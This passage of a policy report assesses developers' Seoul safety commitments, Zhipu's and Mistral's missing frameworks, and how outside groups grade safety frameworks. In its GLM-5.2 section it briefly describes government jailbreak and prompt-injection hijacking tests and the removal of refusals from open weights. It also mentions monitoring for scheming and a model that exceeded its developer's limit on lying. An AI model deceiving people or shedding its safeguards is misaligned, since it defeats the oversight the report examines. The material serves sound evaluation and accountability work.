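Reid Hoffman's remark on the day of the signing showed that Inflection knew what it had promised. MiniMax and 01.AI have a better excuse for missing the deadline, because they joined so late that they may have had only days to write a framework. But they did not publish one in the rest of the year either. Two weeks before the Paris summit, Singer (2025) hoped in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments and publish frameworks alongside their Western counterparts, and two did sign.

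IBM and Samsung are borderline cases because each published something in response to Seoul. METR describes IBM's document as a summary of its existing AI governance practices. Such a summary can help with the Seoul promises on governance and transparency, but it doesn't set out what IBM would do if a model became too dangerous.

Samsung published a safety framework for the on-device AI it sells, meaning models that run on a phone or another appliance. Models that small are far from the frontier, so the framework leaves out the AI that the Seoul commitments cover. Nvidia handled a similar problem better by explaining how it would treat a frontier model if it ever built one. IBM and Samsung did not keep the promise, though they came closer than the six companies that published nothing.

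### Zhipu's signature and its survey answers

Zhipu is the most important of the six because it probably makes the most capable models and was the only Chinese company to sign in May 2024. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in Beijing in 2019. According to Singer, it ranked third in market share among companies selling language models to Chinese businesses. Singer also reports that the organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached other Chinese developers before the summit. Zhipu's promise was public in the region from the start, as the South China Morning Post reported it at the time in *China’s Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft*.

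Two years later, Zhipu was the only one of the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index to answer the survey. When asked about its safety framework, it chose the option "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The institute wrote that option, so the "yet" is not a promise by Zhipu to publish one.

In its other answers, Zhipu said it had a formal process for managing risks when its own staff use its models, though it is less strict than the one for public release. The process covers cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming (a model hiding its aims from its developers) and situational awareness (a model recognising circumstances such as being tested). Zhipu said it logs the inputs and outputs of its models in internal use, keeps the logs for at least 30 days, and monitors for suspicious outputs in real time. It also reported having a Safety Center with more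 than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as filters and preventing jailbreaks.

It also claimed to have all five emergency measures on the institute's list, including a live drill in the past year, a named incident commander, and the ability to return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within twelve hours. The last measure is of limited use because it doesn't affect copies of the model that other people have downloaded.

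Zhipu said it had a written policy of notifying a regulator if tests showed that a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, which the institute defined as a level of risk that bars deployment under the company's own safety framework. This stated policy is stronger than that of OpenAI, which said no written policy required it to notify anyone. But Zhipu has published neither a framework nor a threshold, so either it keeps its threshold private or it answered the question loosely.

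Zhipu gave a similar answer about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It said it had an internal plan for keeping such a system controllable, safe and beneficial, but had not published it because the field was developing rapidly and there were "still many uncertainties" about the solutions. The Seoul text allows for this uncertainty by letting companies change their approach as the science develops. Microsoft and Meta both published frameworks even though they wrote in them that the science was immature.

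The survey also shows gaps in testing. Zhipu commissioned no independent tests of dangerous abilities before releasing its flagship model. It trained a model on potentially dangerous tasks to see how far its abilities could go, but only for deception or autonomy, not for biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. Those three subjects matter a great deal for a company that releases open weights, because an attacker can download the model and do the same training. Since April 2026, Meta has promised to run such tests in the dangerous subjects before any open release.

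Zhipu reported all of this itself, mostly by choosing from a list, and supplied no documents that would let an outsider check it. The institute also found no research by Zhipu on extreme risks published between 2023 and May 2026, compared with 46 publications from Anthropic and four from Alibaba. If Zhipu's answers are accurate, though, it already has much of what goes into a framework, including a list of risks, rules for internal use, an incident plan and someone to notify. It could have published at least as much as Magic, whose framework was mostly a promise to write a fuller one.

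### The chief executive and superintelligence

In October 2025 Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Under the statement, the ban would remain until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. Zhang is the only chief executive of the nine companies in the index whose signature the Future of Life Institute records. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, but none of those companies' leaders did. (The institute organised the statement and counts signatures in its assessment, so it has a stake in treating them as important.)

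The signature is fair evidence that Zhang takes extreme risks seriously. The institute also notes that he and Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, have acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks, although the company's official communications don't mention these risks. But signing the statement placed little burden on Zhipu, because it calls for a ban on every developer and no company has to do anything until that ban exists. A safety framework would limit what Zhipu itself may release. Zhang's signature makes the missing framework harder to explain, since he can't plausibly believe the risks are imaginary.

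### What CAISI found in GLM-5.2

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and made its weights public. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, examined it soon afterwards. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall, it was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in cybersecurity it was about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

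Zhipu had reported no results of its own on cyber abilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while working. The table shows CAISI's findings on safeguards and hijacking.

| Subject | Set-up | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests | 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, then the same requests with the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most, with or without a jailbreak |
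| Building exploits | 10 tasks in which the model develops a working attack on a known flaw in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology | Private set of questions, with and without public jailbreaks | Answered more often and in more detail than US models, but less often than other Chinese models |
| Hijacking | 31 public attacks hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents | No attack succeeded |

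The first two results suggest that GLM-5.2 responds mainly to how a request is worded. It refuses people who say they mean harm, but helps with the same kind of work when nobody mentions a purpose. A competent attacker would not mention one. But security teams also build exploits, to find out which flaws are serious, so a model that refused all such work would be useless to them. Checking who is asking is probably better, but a company can do that only on its own service, not for a model that anyone can download.

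The biology result is more worrying, although it has limits. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but didn't check whether the answers were correct. It also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without filters, while it tested the American models with their developers' filters in place. Zhipu's own service may well have such filters, and CAISI warns that results there could differ. But anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without them and can also remove its remaining tendency to refuse, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

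CAISI belongs to a government that sees Chinese AI companies as rivals, and its safeguard tests are private, so outsiders cannot repeat them. But its findings don't look slanted, because some favor GLM-5.2. CAISI reported that jailbreaks often made the model's answers less detailed, and that it resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models.

The Seoul commitments require signatories to check these risks against thresholds before release. Zhipu may have done so, but it did not publish the results. A foreign government gave the first detailed public account of GLM-5.2's safeguards three weeks after the weights were released.

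### The Chinese AI Safety Commitments

Zhipu has also signed a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of December 2024. An industry alliance guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the effort, and a research institute under the ministry announced it. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because some of the language is identical. He sees a pattern of China starting a domestic project before joining an international one, as it did two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration in 2023.

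The two texts differ most on limits. The quotations in the table are the Future of Life Institute's translations.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Thresholds above which a risk is intolerable, set so that someone can tell whether a model has crossed them | Companies "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Testing | Severe risks, throughout a model's life | Understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
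| Misuse of advanced models | Specific examples of intolerable situations, and a plan for each threshold | Companies strengthen their assessment of misuse "in frontier fields" and prevent it in high-risk scenarios |
| Security | Protection of unreleased weights | Fuller requirements for data and infrastructure, with regular simulated attacks |
| Open-source models | No separate provision | A specific line on appropriate safety measures |

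In some respects the Chinese text is the more practical of the two. It covers ordinary failures in hospitals and banks, which are more likely than a catastrophe, and it addresses open-source releases, where Chinese companies are strongest. But a "realistic" baseline could mean almost anything. The institute checked whether each company had turned its risk tolerance into measurable criteria, and marked this as not applicable to the Chinese commitments. Singer suggests that firm red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies.

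The best argument for accepting the Chinese pledge as a substitute is that a Chinese company may risk more by ignoring it than a Western company risks by ignoring the Seoul commitments. Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities, and Singer notes that the same alliance's work in 2019 and 2020 laid the groundwork for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

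Even so, the pledge cannot substitute for a framework. Seventeen companies signed the same text, which does not specify which risks Zhipu itself would find intolerable, how it would test for them, or when it would hold back a model. One of the institute's reviewers dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Zhipu also promised in Seoul to publish a document, and signing another pledge does not fulfil that promise.

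### Relying on the state

A Chinese company could argue that its government already regulates AI closely, so a voluntary policy would add little. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought that the ratings of Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. They called it "complete passivity" to leave the handling of highly advanced AI entirely to government guidance.

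The institute's own summary of Chinese law suggests that Zhipu has little law to defer to on severe risks. The binding national rules on generative AI, from 2023, require companies to remove unlawful content, adjust their models where necessary and report what happened to the authorities. Similar rules apply to synthetic images and sound. Many Western developers had no comparable duties at the time, but the Chinese rules were not written to address biological weapons or loss of control. Shanghai and Shenzhen require assessments of high-risk systems in advance, but these requirements do not apply directly to Zhipu.

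Non-binding Chinese policy documents do cover severe risks. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* of 2025 calls for strict control over the use of advanced models, so that nobody can make weapons capable of mass killing with them, and for preventing any loss of control that could threaten humanity's survival. A voluntary technical standard on risk management covers much the same risks. Both leave the details to companies, which would normally set them out in a safety framework.

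If Zhipu's survey answers are true, it runs emergency drills, so "complete passivity" is too harsh a description of how it operates. The phrase is a fairer description of what Zhipu has shown the public. Its answers describe channels to the state, with a policy of notifying the regulator and a 24-hour line to government agencies. The Seoul text encourages companies to share sensitive details with their home governments, but in addition to public transparency, not in place of it.

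### Money, and distance from the frontier

A shortage of money was a plausible excuse for Zhipu at the Paris deadline. CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million and reports that revenue had doubled every year since 2022, so its 2024 revenue was probably about $50 million, which is very little for a company training large models. On 8 January 2026 Zhipu became the first major Chinese AI developer to list its shares in Hong Kong, at a market value of $7 billion. By 17 July its market value had risen to about $65 billion, and the company had announced plans to raise more capital in Shanghai.

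Zhipu's market value does not give it cash to spend, and its revenue is still modest. But a framework costs little to write, and xAI's draft was only eight pages long. Carrying one out is expensive, and a small company might reasonably hesitate to publish promises it cannot afford to keep. Zhipu could have limited the cost by copying G42's rule, which exempts weaker models from in-depth tests.

A company that has fallen behind or stopped training large models could also argue that it has no frontier model to assess. That would excuse a short framework, but the company would still need to have one.

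Zhipu would find it awkward to argue that its models fall outside the Seoul definition of frontier AI, because it advertised GLM-5.2 as having coding ability "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8", two of Anthropic's leading models. But CAISI placed GLM-5.2 significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test of software engineering. If CAISI is right, GLM-5.2 was some months behind the frontier and perhaps outside the definition.

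The definition fits open-weight models badly in any case. The most capable models in mid-2026 were closed, and their developers could filter requests, watch for misuse and cut off customers. For someone who wants a model without these controls, the frontier is the best model available for download, which in June 2026 was probably GLM-5.2.

### Mistral and the argument from open weights

Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and its leaders, unlike Zhang, have openly doubted that extreme risks are real. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, said in 2024 that talk of existential risk was ill-defined and had little scientific evidence behind it, and he said the same of the claim that language models could help make biological weapons. He called the pursuit of AGI a "pseudo-religious endeavor". In February 2026 he said warnings about extreme risks were often "distraction tactics", and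 argued that some large companies were using exaggerated fears to lobby for rules that would shut out smaller competitors. He sees AI's influence on how people think and vote as the nearer danger.

This argument has some merit. Large companies benefit from rules that only they can afford to follow, and nobody has shown that a language model has enabled a biological attack. But the evidence of risk has grown since 2024, as Grok 4's virology score and Meta's high rating of Muse Spark show. Mensch's doubts also don't explain why Mistral signed a document about severe risks. A sceptical company could have published thresholds that it expected never to reach, which would not have restricted it if it was right.

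Mistral gave a different argument after the institute published its index in July 2026. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it complained that the index penalised open-source work. It said that because its models are open-weight, businesses decide how to adapt and deploy them and "can build in the specific safety controls their context requires". It also said that it was risky for a few companies to decide "behind closed doors" what was safe for everyone, and that open models which outsiders could examine were the check on that power.

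The argument for letting customers set their own safeguards is good for ordinary harms. A hospital knows better than a model developer what its software should refuse to do, and with the weights it can enforce its own rules. The argument fails for the risks that the Seoul commitments cover, because anyone who wants to attack the hospital can download the same model and have the same control over it, and the hospital's safeguards protect only its own product.

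Mensch takes a similar view of Mistral's military customers, who provide 10 to 15% of its revenue according to the Future of Life Institute. In May 2026 he said that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business", and that a defence ministry had more legitimacy to make them. But he accepted that Mistral was responsible for choosing whom it worked with. When Mistral releases a model's weights to everyone, it gives up that choice too, and decides only whether to release the model.

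A framework would explain how Mistral makes that decision. The Seoul text has no exemption for open models, and Meta published a framework in February 2025 while it was still releasing the Llama weights. Mistral's complaint about closed doors is also an argument for publishing a framework, since the public cannot see how Mistral judges its models before release. Mistral is right that openness lets outsiders check a model, as CAISI did when it downloaded the GLM-5.2 weights and ran its own tests. But CAISI could start only once the weights were public, and by then Zhipu could not recall them, whatever the tests found.

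## How outside reviewers graded the frameworks

No government took responsibility for checking the Seoul commitments, so the main grades come from three non-profit groups. The Midas Project compared what companies had published with what they had promised. SaferAI, a French group specialising in risk management, compared the frameworks with normal practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies' overall safety work, with frameworks as one of six subjects. All three groups put Anthropic first, but their rankings of the other companies differ considerably.

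Proposals for grading frameworks predate most of the frameworks. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggested seven criteria, 21 indicators to make the criteria more concrete, and a scale from A ("gold standard") to F. They published the rubric five months before the Paris deadline, hoping that comparison would push companies to outdo each other, but gave only sample grades to illustrate the scale. METR later recorded which elements each framework contained but did not grade the frameworks.

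### The Midas Project's tracker

The Midas Project released its Seoul Commitment Tracker on the day of the deadline and announced the results on 19 February 2025 in a press release carried by Journal of Cyber Policy. The group divided the pledge into five components and judged the sixteen original signatories on them. Ten companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, missed at least one component. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

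The six that failed are probably the six original signatories that had published no framework for severe risks: Zhipu, Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute, IBM and Samsung. If so, Meta and xAI each received a grade between an F and a B-, and xAI's was for a draft that left its limits blank.

If ten companies missed at least one component, the other six met them all. METR also found six original signatories whose frameworks had thresholds and both kinds of halt condition, but its six include Meta, so the two lists differ. The most likely reason is Meta's exception for security measures that were not commercially practicable, which Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project had criticised that week. Unlike METR, which checked whether a framework contained a promise, Johnston also considered how meaningful the promise was.

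Johnston presented his grades as an opinionated view and advised readers not to take them too seriously. The grades combine his judgement of the commitments as written with any available evidence of what companies had done, so the count of missed components is more useful than the letter grades. The count is also the only result from the three groups that bears directly on whether companies kept their word, because SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute grade against standards that the companies did not promise in Seoul to meet.

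### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, before the Paris deadline. It graded six companies from 0 to 5 on how well they attacked their own models to find flaws, modelled threats and reduced risk. xAI received 0, Meta and Mistral were "very weak", OpenAI and Google DeepMind were "weak", and Anthropic came first, according to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. No company came close to "strong", which required a score above 4. SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* criticises the three leading companies' frameworks for making no explicit reference to decades of literature on managing risk, and for not defining how much risk was tolerable, estimating risks in numbers or searching for risks systematically.

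In that first round SaferAI counted everything a company had published, including research papers and model cards. It now rates only safety frameworks, arguing that a framework is a continuing commitment and that large companies would otherwise gain from publishing more. As a result, Mistral, which broke its promise to publish a framework, no longer gets a score, while companies that published thin frameworks get low ones.

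The fullest account of the current method is by SaferAI's own team. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, which they grouped into four dimensions worth a quarter of the total each:

- **Risk identification** covers known risks, the search for unknown ones, and the steps by which each could lead to harm.
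- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers the maximum risk a company will accept, and the measurable signs that would show whether it has been reached. For each sign of danger, the framework should specify how strong the safeguards must then be.
- **Risk treatment** covers the safeguards themselves, and checks that they still work after release.
- **Risk governance** covers who decides, who may object, who audits the company and what it tells the public.

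Each criterion receives 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0 means the framework does not mention the subject, and 100 means its treatment is exemplary. A promise that a company "will" do something earns more than a statement that it "may". One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked the results. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, with quotations, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact passage.

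The weights within each dimension also affect the overall score. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) reproduces SaferAI's figures from mid-2025, when known risks made up 40% of the first dimension. Half of that depended on covering the risks in the literature, and half on justifying any omissions. Meta scored 25% on the first half and 0% on the second, for an average of 12.5%. The first dimension was worth a quarter of the total, so the two criteria together added only 1.25 points out of 100 to Meta's overall score.

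### SaferAI's results

SaferAI released percentage scores under the new method in July 2025. The title of Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) is a fair summary of them. The later scores from Stelling and colleagues are below.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
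| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
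| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

These percentages are for Anthropic's May 2025 policy, xAI's August 2025 framework and Meta's first framework, and do not reflect the 2026 rewrites. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

The scores are very low, but nobody expected 100% in 2025. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in so young a field. A better yardstick is what they call the peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it copied the best passage on each criterion from its competitors. That score is 54%, three times the median of 18%. This is good evidence that the companies could have promised more, since each of those promises was already in some company's framework.

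Some of the best passages come from companies well behind the frontier. G42 scored 90% for its risk committee of senior managers, Amazon 74% for describing how it protects model weights, and Naver 90% for its testing timetable. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. Naver fits this explanation, since it commits to a firm testing timetable but sets no threshold for the results.

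Meta did well for working backwards from specific catastrophes. It had the highest score for modelling how harm could occur (41%) and scored 75% for describing the outcomes it would not tolerate. But it scored only 10% on the standard its safeguards had to meet, because it promised to reduce risk to "moderate" without clearly defining the word. It also scored 10% for describing its security measures.

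xAI's results are even more uneven. Stelling and colleagues call its breakdown of weapons-making into five steps the industry's leading practice, and xAI matches Google DeepMind on risk identification. It then scores 5% on risk treatment, the lowest of the twelve. On security, it had stated only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", which earned it nothing.

xAI also lost points by revising its framework. The February 2025 draft had committed the company to letting outside red teams test its safeguards, and the August version offered such teams only unredacted copies of its publications, and only as something it "may" do. Google DeepMind lost points in the same way when it replaced version 2.0 with version 3.0. It had previously named three internal councils with a part in overseeing the framework, for example, and now referred to an "appropriate governance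 function". Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may change its public text without changing what it does, but neither company gave outsiders the explanation they would need to judge.

### How robust the percentages are

Meta's lead over Google DeepMind got some attention because other reviewers ranked Google DeepMind higher. AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% for overall safety work. Stelling and colleagues explain that SaferAI counts only explicit commitments in frameworks, where Google DeepMind uses more discretionary language. They say AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute also count things such as research and model cards.

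That explanation is reasonable, but Meta's lead is tiny. Across the four dimensions in the table, Meta averages 21.25 and Google DeepMind 20.5. If risk treatment counted double, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.8 to 21, so these figures don't show that Meta had the better framework.

G42's third place is also sensitive to the weights. Without governance, its average would drop from 24% to just under 20%, behind both Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues also gave G42 the highest score for security thresholds, 90%, although G42 describes two of its four security levels in nearly the same words. This need not mean favouritism, because a company advised by the people who write the criteria will naturally cover them in its framework. Stelling and colleagues say they score whether a framework describes a process,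 not whether the process is any good.

A few scores seem inconsistent with the documents. Four companies, apparently OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, share the top score of 50% for promises to halt development, and the other eight score 25% or less. If so, Microsoft scored below xAI, even though Microsoft's promise to pause development and deployment nearly repeats the Seoul text and xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Stelling and colleagues also write that no company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a minimum rate of refusals, but the xAI framework they assessed required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The first judgement helped xAI and the second hurt it, so they look like mistakes rather than bias.

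Comparisons over time are even weaker. In mid-2025 SaferAI gave Meta 33% for risk identification, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) records 36% for Meta on the second dimension. In the later study those scores fell to 23% and 27%, although Meta had kept its first framework with few if any changes. They fell partly because the criteria became stricter. One criterion initially required a company to define its tolerance for "most" risks, and later for all of them. xAI's score on that criterion fell from 90% to 50% because it had not defined a tolerance for loss of control.

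xAI's score for the whole subject of risk tolerance fell from 57% to 13%. Its draft had led all five companies in mid-2025, largely for putting numbers on the harm it worried about. The August framework had the same numbers but earned almost no credit for them. Stelling and colleagues describe their method as fixed over time, so that outsiders can track progress. Changes of this size without matching changes in the text mean that a reader should compare companies within a round, and be very careful about comparing rounds.

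### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index. The first, in December 2024, had 42 indicators and gave Meta an F overall, as Tom's Guide reported in *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. The fourth, in July 2026, had 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The safety frameworks domain has four indicators, which correspond to SaferAI's four dimensions.

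The institute's staff collect public documents, news reports, test results and companies' answers to a survey. They arrange this evidence in a grading sheet for each domain and send the sheets to a panel of outside experts. In 2026 the panel had seven members, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who had commented on the Seoul commitments when the companies signed them. Each expert gives every company a letter grade in each domain the expert reviews. The institute converts the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and 0 for an F, and averages them. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

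These are the grades for safety frameworks in the three editions since the Paris deadline.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D+ | D |
| Zhipu | F | D- | D- |
| Alibaba | Not graded | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F |

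Meta did better after it rewrote its framework in April 2026. The reviewers praised the framework's "strong threat modeling" but thought it inadequate on chemical and biological risks. They also criticized Meta for not disclosing its thresholds, which is only partly fair because the new version published figures for hacking tests.

xAI's D concerns its framework of December 2025, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, four weeks before xAI removed its numerical limits. Even with the limits in place, the reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding", since nobody at the company had defined authority to act on them. xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1, which exceeded its limit on lying, supports that view. The June 2026 version could move the grade either way.

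Anthropic's average grade rose to B-, even though one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat from an earlier promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Other reviewers credited Anthropic for its detailed definitions, a senior officer responsible for the policy, and outside checks on whether it follows its own procedures.

### How the choice of measure changes the order

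The overall ranking gets most of the attention. In July 2026, Axios led its list of results with Meta's rise from sixth to fourth and xAI's fall from fourth to seventh. xAI ranks below Zhipu overall, but it has a higher frameworks grade than Zhipu, which has no framework. Most of the difference comes from another domain, current harms, shown beside the frameworks grade in the table.

| Company, Summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Overall score and grade |
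|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B- | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | C- | D- | 1.32 (D+) |
| Zhipu | D- | C- | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba | D- | C- | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.33 (F) |

The current harms domain covers how models do on standard safety tests, along with privacy, military use and serious incidents. The reviewers gave xAI an F there, citing reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs. Zhipu got a C-, which is worth 1.7 points, while an F is worth zero. Averaged over the six domains, that difference comes to about 0.28 points, slightly more than Zhipu's overall lead of 0.23. Zhipu does not have a higher letter grade than xAI in any of the other five domains.

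This is a good reason to rank xAI low as a company, but it has little to do with whether xAI kept its Seoul commitments. The frameworks grade is more relevant to that question, and xAI belongs above Zhipu because it published something and Zhipu did not.

Some movements in the ranking are also smaller than they sound. In Winter 2025, xAI had 1.17, Zhipu 1.12 and Meta 1.10, so the companies in fourth, fifth and sixth place were 0.07 apart. Meta's later lead over Zhipu is much clearer, at 0.44. OpenAI's overall grade dropped from C+ to C because its score went from 2.31 to 2.28, on either side of the boundary at 2.3. (The institute's own text still gives it a C+ in one place.)

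### Whether the index is reliable

The experts decide how much each indicator matters. The institute defends this as a way to use their judgement, and an expert can notice when a well-organised framework leaves hard questions unanswered, which a checklist may not show. But not every expert grades every domain, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a D+ means that the experts agreed or that a B and an F were combined.

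xAI's grade shows the problem. It fell from D+ to D between the last two editions, although the December 2025 framework was, if anything, slightly stricter than the one before it. The panel had gained a new member, and xAI had refused or neglected to answer the survey for the first time since the index began. The reviewers may also have lost patience with a company that ignored its own limit. Any of these could account for a third of a letter grade, so a change of that size is too small to interpret.

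The index takes its four framework indicators from SaferAI and bases its evidence partly on SaferAI's, so it is not fully independent of SaferAI's ratings. If SaferAI overlooks a passage, the panel may well never see it. When both groups find that frameworks lack measurable thresholds, for instance, that is closer to one finding than two. The index and the ratings can still look like separate confirmations, and the institute presented both in its newsletter, *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?*

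SaferAI and the panel grade separately and sometimes disagree. The grading material for Summer 2025 included SaferAI's percentages, which put Meta first among five companies on both risk identification and risk analysis, but the panel gave Meta a D+, below Anthropic and OpenAI. The two groups disagreed more sharply over Google DeepMind. SaferAI lowered its scores for several parts of the framework when version 3.0 replaced version 2.0, while the panel raised the company from D+ to C+ over roughly the same period. Both used the same indicators. The panel probably gave more credit for the new version's wider range of risks, and SaferAI probably gave more weight to its vaguer promises. Neither is wrong, but Google DeepMind's place relative to Meta is a matter of judgement.

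The Future of Life Institute campaigns for binding rules on AI, and bad grades help its case. When the Winter 2025 edition of its index came out, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, blamed the results on a lack of regulation (Kulp, *It's 'kind of jarring'*, 2025). Companies also score higher on the index for supporting safety laws and for endorsing the institute's statement against superintelligence, which Zhipu's chief executive signed.

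The statement is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, moving from an F to an A on this one would add 0.4 to the domain score and about 0.07 to the overall score. That could easily account for Zhipu's 0.01 lead over Alibaba, but not for its lead over xAI. The statement should not affect the frameworks grades, which use other indicators. The institute says it chose the panel of outside experts for their lack of conflicts of interest, though at least one, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

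The institute's political aims therefore give readers more reason to distrust its headlines than its grades for the frameworks. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the scores do not certify any model as safe. The scores depend mostly on what companies choose to reveal, and the institute admits it cannot verify the information they provide.

Mistral's complaint that the index penalises open-source work has some basis. One indicator in the current harms domain measures whether a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, which a company that releases its weights can hardly do. SaferAI's criteria on protecting weights from theft likewise make little sense for weights that anyone can download.

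But Zhipu also releases its weights, and it received a C- for current harms while Mistral got an F. The institute describes Mistral's results on standard safety tests as significantly worse than other companies'. The complaint barely applies to frameworks, since Mistral could have published one without closing any of its models.

In the Summer 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute warned that its standards might be unfair to Chinese companies. It graded them on self-governance and openness, which are less common in Chinese corporate culture, and China already had AI regulations, so companies there had less need for their own policies. By 2026, the institute was giving its review panel a summary of Chinese law for each domain as context for judging the evidence.

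That correction is sensible where Chinese law is demanding, such as on the labelling of synthetic images. It should matter little for frameworks, because China's binding rules barely address severe risks. The reviewers seem to have agreed, since they gave DeepSeek an F even though it operates under the same national laws as Zhipu and Alibaba.

Signing the Seoul commitments also made little difference to the grades. Zhipu signed and Alibaba did not, but both received a D- for frameworks and a D for information sharing, the domain that includes the Seoul commitments as an indicator. Mistral also signed and failed. The institute reports that companies without a framework received a little credit for signing relevant pledges, and that Zhipu and Alibaba received a little more for having dedicated safety teams.

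## New legal duties and weaker pledges by the leading companies, 2025 to 2026

The Seoul commitments had no legal force, but by August 2026 the European Union and California had enforceable rules requiring large AI developers to have safety frameworks. Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attached more conditions to their promises to halt dangerous work.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could start enforcing them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall.

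A company can comply with the Act by following a code of practice that 13 independent experts drew up. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines does not get the legal certainty that signatories do, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It must then show that it complies in some other way (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

The code's chapter on safety and security is stricter than the Seoul text in places. METR quotes a passage requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories must also base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether its risks are acceptable. If they change their framework, they must record how and why. The Future of Life Institute says they report on their models to the EU AI Office, which oversees the rules.

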